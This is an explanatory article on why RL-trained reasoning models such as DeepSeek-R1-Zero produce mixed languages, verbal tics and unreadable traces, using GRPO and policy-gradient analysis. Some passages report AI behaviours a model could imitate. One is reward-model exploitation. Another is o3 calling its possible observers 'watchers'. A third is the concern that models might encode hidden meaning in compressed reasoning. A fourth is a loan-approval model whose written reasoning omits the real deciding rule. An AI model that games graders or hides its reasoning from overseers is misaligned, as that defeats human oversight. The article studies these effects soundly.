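# Unrewarded quirks in the reasoning of AI models trained by reinforcement: mixed languages, verbal tics and unreadable text

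## How reasoning models are trained and which parts of their output go unrewarded

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. During this kind of training, developers often score only the final answer and set no conditions on how the trace reads. Several models have produced strange traces. Some switch between Chinese and English, some overuse a few words, and some are too garbled for a person to follow, even when the final answer is correct. Nothing in the reward favors such text, but whether it fades, persists or grows depends on how the training works.

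A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, then a program samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any kind of text. If it is given a competition problem, it may write a solution, but it may also write more problems or a forum argument about the first one.

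Developers then train the model further to make it useful, usually with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts and responses they approve of, and train the model to imitate the responses token by token. The model picks up the language, layout and tone of the examples as well as their content. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating examples. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

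Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Training is called outcome-only when the reward depends on the final answer and, at most, a simple check of format.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an unusually well-documented product of outcome-only training. DeepSeek presented it in the January 2025 preprint *DeepSeek-R1*. That September, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The same work produced R1, a more polished model for general use. An outside researcher calls R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*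 (2025).

R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Most of that text was Chinese or English, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's paper, and it included a large amount of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many examples of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not set out to include. R1-Zero's habits of expression could therefore have come from several sources that predate any reward.

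DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning when it trained R1-Zero. The developers suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model could discover, partly because people tend to leave out their reflection and checking. Skipping this stage also meant that DeepSeek never showed the model what a reasoning trace should sound like. For R1, DeepSeek did supply example traces, which annotators had helped rework into a natural, conversational style. R1 tends to write "I", while R1-Zero more often writes "we" or avoids the first person.

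The only guidance in R1-Zero's prompt was a short template in English. It describes an assistant that first thinks and then answers, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. It specifies no language, tone or length. Guo and colleagues kept it this bare on purpose, so that they could watch the model develop without steering the content. The reward was just as plain:

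$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy term depends on whether the answer is right. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. For code, a program runs the solution against test cases. The format term depends on whether the reasoning is between its tags, and the two terms have equal weight. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Rewarding proofs would have required grading the written reasoning itself, because in a proof the reasoning is the answer.

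DeepSeek also did not use a neural reward model here, meaning a second network that grades outputs, because models tend to learn to exploit the weaknesses of such graders during large-scale training. Such a network might have given fluent prose a higher score, which a program that compares two numbers cannot do. Rewriting the entire trace in Finnish would not change the reward, as long as the tags and the answer stayed the same.

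With training on only this signal, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. Late in training, the word "wait" also became much more frequent.

R1's later training covered writing and general questions, for which DeepSeek did use neural reward models. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the whole output, including the reasoning trace, and added another reward for keeping to one language.

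### One step of training

The algorithm behind R1-Zero is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In one step of R1-Zero's training the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 outputs for each, 512 in all, every output consisting of a trace and an answer. The scoring program gave each output its reward. The algorithm then compared the 16 rewards for each question with one another and computed an advantage for every output:

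$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group (16 for R1-Zero), and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Finally, the algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

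Two mechanisms limit the adjustment. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty is the only part of the objective that directly affects the wording of the trace, since it discourages text that the reference copy would be unlikely to write. It constrained R1-Zero only loosely. DeepSeek set its strength at 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps of a run that lasted 10,400.

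*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the formula with a model that writes five outputs for one mathematics problem. Three are correct and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.49, which gives each correct output an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22.

The advantages become lopsided when success is rare. If only one output in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces whatever the correct output happens to contain. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes about the same formula. Subtracting the mean also cancels the format reward when every output in a group uses the tags correctly, so only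 the answer affects the advantages in that group.

The advantage applies to the whole output, which matters most for odd text. When the reward comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an output, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, from November 2026, still follows that rule. Suppose a correct trace contains a clever substitution, a check of the arithmetic, a Chinese clause in the middle of an English sentence and a word that occurs six times in a row for no reason. All four get the same advantage, and the algorithm doesn't record which of them led to the answer.

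R1-Zero's training used neither of two finer-grained methods that can give tokens within one output different advantages. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in the output onward. According to the supplement, this is difficult with long traces because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, which makes a partial trace a poor guide to the final reward. *DeepSeekMath* also explored process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward.

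### Mixed languages, verbal tics and unreadable text

Language mixing means switching between human languages within one trace, or reasoning in a language other than the prompt's. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a typical case in which QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, switches to English partway through a Chinese solution and writes "wait, let me double check this". R1-Zero also combined English and Chinese in some of its traces.

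A verbal tic is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than ordinary text does. The Decoder reported on a study in which "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared much more often in traces than in general web text. Some tics have a fairly stable meaning. The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes OpenAI's model o3 using "watchers" for the people who might be looking at its trace. The meaning of "overshadow", however, shifts from one passage to the next.

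Readability is how easily a person or another model can follow a trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue that researchers should also assess reasoning models by how their traces interact with weaker models. *CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a response is corrupted, irrelevant or impossible to interpret. The line "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", which 1a3orn reproduces, would score badly on any such measure.

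In the first version of their paper, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes, DeepSeek's developers wrote that R1-Zero's "content is often not suitable for reading". On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the user unakar reported in the thread *readability and language mixing issues* that they had tested many samples and found the output quite normal, but a reply complained of mixed languages. The thread contains no logs, so it is weak evidence either way. The Nature paper says language mixing happened "occasionally", which is compatible with both users' experiences.

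### What "unrewarded" can mean

The word "unrewarded" can refer to several different claims about these quirks, and people often confuse those claims when they argue about strange reasoning traces.

In the strict sense, a trait is unrewarded if no term of the reward function refers to it, whether or not the trait helps the model. Anyone can check this by reading the reward function, without looking at any traces. R1-Zero's reward function refers to the tags but not to the choice of language or words.

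A stronger claim is that the trait is useless, meaning the model would reach the right answer just as often without it. Because this claim is causal, researchers have to test it by removing or forcing the trait and measuring how accuracy changes. Reading the reward function or the trace is not enough, even if the text looks pointless.

A trait can also be uncorrelated with reward, meaning that among a model's outputs for the same question, those with the trait score the same on average as those without it. Comparing the scores is enough to check this, but the correlation can differ from the trait's causal effect on reward. Suppose a model re-checks its work mainly when a calculation has already gone wrong. Re-checking would rescue some of those outputs, but most of them would still fail, so it would be correlated with low reward even though it helps.

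The reverse case matters more for gibberish and tics, since a useless habit can be reinforced just because it appears in outputs that earn high reward. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. In a language model, successful outputs might happen to repeat a word just after a piece of good reasoning. The update makes both the reasoning and the repetition slightly more probable, so the repetition is more likely to follow the next time the model reasons that way. 1a3orn offers this as one of six hypotheses for why traces turn strange, but the mechanism it relies on is GRPO's shared advantage.

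A small imbalance within a group of outputs can reinforce a quirk. In a group of 16 outputs with eight correct, each correct output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a pointless repetition appears in four correct outputs and four wrong ones, the pushes for and against it roughly cancel. If it appears in six correct outputs and two wrong ones, the net push is about +4, and the update favours the repetition. The formula gives the same result whether the split reflects a real link with good reasoning or chance.

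Training can reinforce a trait even if no part of the reward refers to it. Meta's developers ran into this with CWM, a model for writing code. According to a passage from their paper, quoted by a reader beneath 1a3orn's essay, gibberish typically lowers the reward and declines early in reinforcement learning, but it can increase later, when some gibberish outputs succeed and the training reinforces them. They saw this especially in software-engineering tasks where the model works as an agent.

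## What policy-gradient theory predicts for text the reward ignores

A short formula allows for both the early decline and the later increase of gibberish in CWM's training. It gives how strongly outcome-only training pushes the frequency of a text feature up or down. The direction depends only on whether outputs with the feature succeed more or less often than outputs without it on the same question.

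### The push on a trait

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. "Policy" is the usual name for the model when we treat it as a set of probabilities over outputs. Write $\pi(o \mid q)$ for the probability that the model answers question $q$ with output $o$, and $R(o)$ for the reward of that output. On average, a policy-gradient method moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[(R(o) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(o \mid q)\big]$$

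Here $\nabla \log \pi(o \mid q)$ is the change in parameters that makes $o$ more probable, and the average is over outputs that the model writes. The baseline $b$, which in GRPO is the mean reward of the group, reduces noise. It does not change the average direction, because probabilities sum to 1 and an equal push on every output therefore cancels out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof token by token.

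Now take any trait, such as a verbal tic. Let $T$ be 1 for outputs that contain it and 0 for the rest, let $p$ be the share of outputs that contain it, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the success rates with and without it. Suppose the model had one dial that set how common the tic was and left everything else about its outputs alone. If we measure the dial's position in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, turning it up changes the log-probability of an output at the rate $T - p$. The average push on the dial is then

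$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)(T - p)\big] = \text{Cov}(R, T) = p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

When outputs with and without the tic succeed equally often, the push is zero. Training neither reinforces the tic nor removes it.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that in large groups this only rescales the average update for each question, and that smaller groups add an error of order $1/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size. If a tic is independent of success, the average push on it is exactly zero at any group size, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and the tic is equally likely to occur with any of them.

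A model might write more gibberish on hard problems, where it usually fails, so that gibberish correlates with failure across the training set. This correlation doesn't train the model to avoid gibberish, because each output is compared only with others that answer the same question.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing the prediction that a trait uncorrelated with reward has zero expected change. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, and added random errors to the checker's verdicts. In one setting, the checker approved half of the correct programs and half of the wrong ones, so correctness was uncorrelated with reward. Accuracy on held-out problems changed little, from about 12.8% to 13.4%. It reached 20.8% with a reliable checker and fell to 0.16% with a checker slightly more likely to approve a wrong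 program than a correct one. The trait in this experiment was correctness rather than a verbal tic, but the policy-gradient formula applies equally to both.

To see how fast a trait grows, suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every whole output by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Rad and colleagues derive this rule for steps that raise the average advantage while a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. Add up the probabilities of all outputs with the tic, do the same for those without it, and divide one sum by the other. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

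$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \eta\,\frac{s_1 - s_0}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The log-odds of the tic therefore change at a rate proportional to the reward gap. Plain gradient steps on the dial would add the factor $p(1-p)$ from the earlier formula, so a tic in 1% of outputs would start to grow about 19 times more slowly than a tic in 25% of them. Biologists use equations of the same form for types that compete in a population, and Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection for that reason.

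### A worked example

Suppose again that eight of a group of 16 outputs are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1, but this time a tic appears in four of the 16 at random. There are 1,820 ways to choose those four outputs, and 784 of these combinations contain two correct outputs and two wrong ones.

| Correct outputs among the four with the tic | Probability | Net push on the tic |
|---|---|---|
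| 0 | 3.8% | −4 |
| 1 | 24.6% | −2 |
| 2 | 43.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 24.6% | +2 |
| 4 | 3.8% | +4 |

The pushes cancel in 43% of groups. In the other 57%, the update makes the tic more or less common, even though the tic has nothing to do with success. The net push averages zero over all groups, but in a typical group it is about 1.8 in either direction.

Now suppose outputs with the tic succeed 57.5% of the time and the rest 47.5%, which keeps the overall rate at 50%. The average push becomes about +0.6 per group. It would be unnoticeable in a single group, where the random part is three times as large, but over many groups the random part partly cancels out. Over 100 steps with 32 such questions per step, as in R1-Zero's training, the average push adds up to about 1,900 and the random part to about 100.

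With a step size of 0.05, the tic's log-odds rise by 0.01 at each step. The tic appears in 25% of outputs at the start, 48% after 100 steps, 71% after 200, 87% after 300 and 95% after 400.

This growth requires the 10-point gap to last, which it can't do on a single question. Once the model answers that question correctly every time, all advantages are zero. Under exponential reweighting, the tic's share of outputs has by then risen only to about 29%, which was its share of the correct outputs at the start. For the tic to reach 95%, the model needs new questions that it fails about half the time, and the habit has to carry over from one question to the next. *Physics of RL*, a post that models how patterns of reasoning spread during training, includes this kind of transfer between training environments. Its author presents the model as a toy whose assumptions still need to be tested by experiment.

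### Common variants can crowd out rare ones

The dial is a simplification, because a network may learn "correct solution with the tic" and "correct solution without it" as two separate behaviors, and then a neutral trait can still change.

In the balanced group, the tic appears in two of the eight correct outputs and two of the eight wrong ones. If one dial controls the tic in all outputs, the pushes of +2 and −2 cancel. If each combination of correctness and tic has its own dial, correct outputs without the tic get +6 and those with it get +2, so the tic becomes rarer among correct outputs. Wrong outputs without the tic get −6 and those with it get −2, so the tic becomes more common among wrong outputs. The tic fades overall as the model improves, because most of its outputs are then correct.

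Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the general version for correct outputs. Take two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ that earn exactly the same reward. If the model samples $K$ outputs and $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct one, the expected change in their log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta A^+ K \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

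The more common solution gains probability because the model samples it more often, and each sample brings another update. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effect from the counts within a single group. Lochab and colleagues started a toy model with equal probabilities on its correct outputs, and training concentrated on one of them at random.

This qualifies the zero-push result, because it can make some quirks more common and others rarer. A habit already present in most traces could become nearly universal, and language mixing in a small minority of traces could die out, even if neither affects the reward. How far this happens in a large model depends on how much of the network the versions with and without the quirk share, and a proof about separate solutions cannot establish that.

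### How an unrewarded trait survives or spreads

There are five routes by which a trait can persist or grow without any term of the reward referring to it:

- the model inherits it from the base model;
- it helps the model reach the right answer;
- it goes along with success by accident;
- sampling noise makes it more common;
- the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, favors it as a side effect.

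Inheritance is the simplest explanation for a quirk, since a trait that training pushes neither up nor down stays as it was in the base model. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero's base model and found "Aha" and "wait" in its answers before any reinforcement learning. Pet phrases also differed between families of base models. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's language mixing also came from its base model, which was trained on bilingual text. Some odd wording may be shorthand that the model picked up from people's notes.

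Training can also amplify habits inherited from the base model. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that correct outputs the base model already favored are more likely to gain probability, and gain more of it. Training therefore does little to suppress a common inherited habit unless the habit lowers reward. Very rare quirks are unlikely to be reinforced, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. A quirk that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16.

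A useful habit becomes more common directly through the reward gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies this argument to sound reasoning. The reward does not grade the reasoning, but sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, so GRPO makes it more common. A strange habit that helped the model reach correct answers would spread in the same way, and so would a choice of language in training runs where it correlates with success. The habit stops spreading once the model does equally well without it.

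Liu and colleagues tested whether "wait" and the re-checking that follows it are useful in this sense, as people often assume. They sampled 100 responses per question from the fully trained R1-Zero and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. This comparison measures the reward gap directly, but only at the end of training. The gap may have been larger earlier, and it can differ from the causal effect of re-checking.

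An accidental correlation with reward affects the update in the same way as real usefulness, so GRPO may reward redundant or spurious reasoning, as *STRIDE* (2026) notes. If a model repeats a word whenever it uses a good method, the repetition spreads along with the method. Once nearly all outputs use the method, the repetition no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and the update stops reinforcing it. More varied samples reduce this effect, because outputs that use the method without the repetition weaken the correlation between the repetition and reward.

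Sampling noise appears in 57% of groups in the worked example. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The swings are most lopsided on hard questions. If only one of 16 outputs is correct and the tic is again in four of them, there is a one-in-four chance that the correct output contains the tic, which then gets a push of about +3.1. Otherwise the push is about −1.0. The average is still zero, but a lucky coincidence has a large effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies the same problem for correct outputs that the model reached by chance.

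Larger groups and more questions per step reduce the noise. The penalty for straying from a reference model opposes it more directly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simple model that, without this penalty, GRPO eventually collapses onto a single option even when several are equally good. With the penalty, equally rewarded options keep their initial proportions. The reason is visible in the best possible policy under such a penalty, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

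$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves inherited quirks as well as preventing new ones.

DeepSeek's regular resets of the reference model weakened this restraint. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to balance its freedom to explore against stable training. Suppose noise has carried a tic from 25% of outputs to 40%. The pull back toward the reference in Rad and colleagues' equations is proportional to the distance in log-odds, which here is 0.69. The next reset reduces that distance to zero, and the pull then holds the tic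 near 40%, resisting a decline as much as a further rise. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues did so because a rule-based checker, unlike a neural reward model, stays reliable when the model's outputs change.

### Length normalization and other artifacts of the loss

The loss function can push on a trait that is completely uncorrelated with reward. The best-known case is length normalization. The usual GRPO objective takes the average over the tokens of each output, which means that it divides the output's contribution by its length $|o_i|$:

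$$\text{contribution of output } i = \frac{A_i \times (\text{sum of the updates for its tokens})}{|o_i|}$$

If two wrong outputs each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.001 in an output of 1,000 tokens but only −0.000125 in one of 8,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors shorter correct outputs and longer wrong ones. Adding filler to a wrong output reduces the penalty on each of its other tokens.

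The effect on a tic depends on how its frequency varies with output length. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters and its incorrect ones 8,206. If a tic occurs exactly once in every output, then at those average lengths each appearance in a wrong output counts only about 60% as much as one in a correct output, and the net update favors the tic. If it occurs once every thousand characters, the longer outputs contain proportionally more of it and the bias cancels. These figures are only illustrative, because wrong answers come more often from hard questions, which need longer responses. The difference in length is probably smaller within a group, where all outputs answer the same question.

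Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO, and named the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. They found the same length bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it. It is less clear that the bias affected R1-Zero, because the objective that Guo and colleagues print treats each output as a whole and doesn't divide by length.

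Some sampling programs draw only from the most probable tokens, while the training update uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments in which this mismatch could make a model's choice of tokens much more random within 100 steps. With exact sampling, the same update rule never raised the randomness above its starting level. A model trained with this mismatch could therefore write increasingly erratic text for reasons unrelated to the task.

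Correcting the loss or the sampler would fix each of these artifacts, but more data or a longer run would not.

### Vestigial reasoning

In the LessWrong forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that many steps in a reasoning trace are leftovers from training, like vestigial organs. Early on, a step appears in outputs that earn high reward, perhaps because it helps or by luck, and training reinforces it. Later the network learns to work out the answer internally, without writing the step down. Outputs with and without the step now score the same, so training doesn't favor dropping it. Biddulph concludes that readers of a trace should ask why similar traces once coincided with high reward, instead of assuming that every step helps.

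The main evidence comes from a loan-approval task in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters to follow simple hidden rules, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned the rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. In a follow-up test, Arditi forced a trained model to give its recommendation immediately. Its decisions had matched the rule 99.5% of the time with reasoning, but matched only 73.6% of the time without it, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning.

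Biddulph takes this to show that the written reasoning is mostly vestigial, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. I would draw a weaker conclusion. There are only two possible recommendations, so if guessing matches the rule half the time, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. Either the written reasoning still influenced the recommendations or the unfamiliar format was quite disruptive, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

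Another result from the same task supports the argument better. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and measured, before training, whether outputs that mentioned the relevant attribute were more often correct. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more if those outputs were more often correct, and less if they were less often correct. For example, under the rule "approve if net income is below zero", a model that brings up income usually draws the sensible conclusion and gets the answer wrong, so reasoning that ignores or plays down income does better. The formula $p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$ predicts the same pattern, because the direction of change depends on the sign of the initial gap, $s_1 - s_0$.

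The derivation supports both halves of Biddulph's argument. A useless reasoning step can grow while it is correlated with reward, and when the correlation ends, the push is zero. The step can still drift, a more common variant can crowd it out, and even a small reduction in reward will gradually remove it. In the worked example, suppose the tic has reached 95% of outputs and now lowers the success rate by one point. Its log-odds fall by 0.001 per training step, so it drops to 50% of outputs after about 2,900 training steps, well within the length of R1-Zero's run. Useless text would survive best in a short run, or on questions that the model nearly always gets right, where most groups give no signal.

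Useless steps are often harmful, because long traces can run out of space. Biddulph suggests this may explain why an OpenAI model left out words such as "the" and "is" while still writing long, pointless passages. A commenter on the post suspects that an explicit length penalty would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning, and Biddulph agrees that it probably would. In the formula, the penalty gives every useless token a negative reward gap. Training with the penalty is no longer outcome-only, though, and Biddulph worries that the penalty would encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens.

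Theoretical evidence also suggests that outcome-only training can remove detours without such a penalty. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer model that must follow a chain of linked points to its end. The model can earn nearly full reward by walking straight along the chain or by wandering back and forth for any number of steps. Policy gradient still leads it to the direct route if the training data contains enough easy examples. One plausible reason is that each extra step is another chance to slip onto the wrong chain, so wandering slightly lowers the expected reward during learning. The result concerns the steps of an algorithm in a very small model, and the same pressure might not apply to a filler word that carries no risk of error.

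### What each route predicts

Usefulness and accidental correlation are the hardest routes to tell apart. Both produce a positive reward gap and steady growth during training, so only removing or forcing the trait can separate them. As the loan experiment illustrates, even that test can mislead, since accuracy may fall simply because the edited text is unlike anything the model saw in training. Repeated runs from the same base model would help tell the other routes apart.

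| Route | What to expect during training | What to expect if someone removes the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The trait is already present in the base model, and repeated runs show the same one. A different base model brings different quirks. | Little change in accuracy |
| Usefulness | It grows in every run, fastest where it helps most. | Accuracy falls, even after the model has had time to adapt |
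| Accidental correlation | It grows while outputs with it score higher, then levels off when the link disappears. | Little change, despite the earlier link with success |
| Sampling noise | Different runs develop different quirks, and larger groups or a fixed reference model reduce the differences. | Little change |
| Artifact of the loss | It appears in every run with the same loss and weakens when developers correct the loss, even if accuracy stays the same. | Little change, or shorter outputs with the same accuracy |

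## What developers saw change in word use during training

The best available evidence on when a quirk appears comes from checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Anyone with these copies can give each one the same problems and compare the words it writes. Most developers release only the final copy, so the published evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek, OpenAI and a few open projects that release intermediate checkpoints.

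### Reflective words in R1-Zero

DeepSeek counted ten words that it took as signs of reflection. Three human experts each suggested several words, and together they merged their suggestions into one list: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Guo and colleagues report that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training.

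"Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Judging by the scales of the two charts, it made up only about a tenth of the total at its peak. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the sudden increase an "aha moment" and gives an example in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and returns to the original equation. Guo and colleagues take the timing to mean that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

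These counts are totals, though, and R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same period. A trace six times as long in the same style would contain about six times as many uses of "but", so the five- to sevenfold rise is compatible with a constant or even falling rate per thousand tokens.

"Wait" was almost absent at first, so longer traces alone probably don't explain its spike. At step 8,200, around the time of the spike, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Under the old limit, a trace that kept re-checking its work risked being cut off before it reached an answer and getting no reward. Under the new one, the same trace could finish. The change may therefore have increased the reward advantage of heavy re-checking, even if each re-check was no more useful than before. Guo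 and colleagues say only that the spikes came "after step 8000", so it is unclear whether they began before the change.

DeepSeek reported these counts for a single run, so the checkpoints can show when a change happened but not what caused it. To isolate the effect of the new limit, developers would need to train the same base model again with the old limit throughout. To isolate the effect of the reward, they would need a run with, for example, random rewards.

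### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons for the word "wait". They tested 120 models and checkpoints on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and measured how often each wrote the word per 1,000 tokens, which adjusts for length.

In 18 runs, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The exception started from Qwen3-4B and reached 0.29. Kou and colleagues suspect that this base model already had a latent tendency to use the word, since Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data.

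The word usually arrived through training data. The table gives some of their measurements.

| Model and training stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after | Accuracy on MATH-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |
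| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning from the base model | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning from the base model | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |

OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released the model from every stage of training. "Wait" was rare after the main pretraining and became common during mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data, which here included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate. Liu and colleagues found "wait" in the answers of R1-Zero's base model, so the late spike in R1-Zero may also have amplified a word the model already used.

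Reinforcement learning doesn't always make "wait" more common. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for diverging from a reference model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base model's, while in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. If the word simply helped the model reach correct answers, its rate should have risen in both runs. Some detail of the training recipe must also matter, but Kou and colleagues have not identified which one.

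They also planted the word in a model that lacked it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait". This raised the rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of their version of GRPO, the word did not occur in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also almost disappeared when they used a much higher length limit. This makes it less likely that training removed "wait" simply by favoring short answers, since nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and received no reward. When they planted "Next" instead, about 12% of it remained after training.

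### A tic or a useful habit?

Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3 checkpoints write "wait" in response to errors, as they should if the habit is useful. They gave the checkpoints partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. By the end of reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better signal of errors, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose its connection to them.

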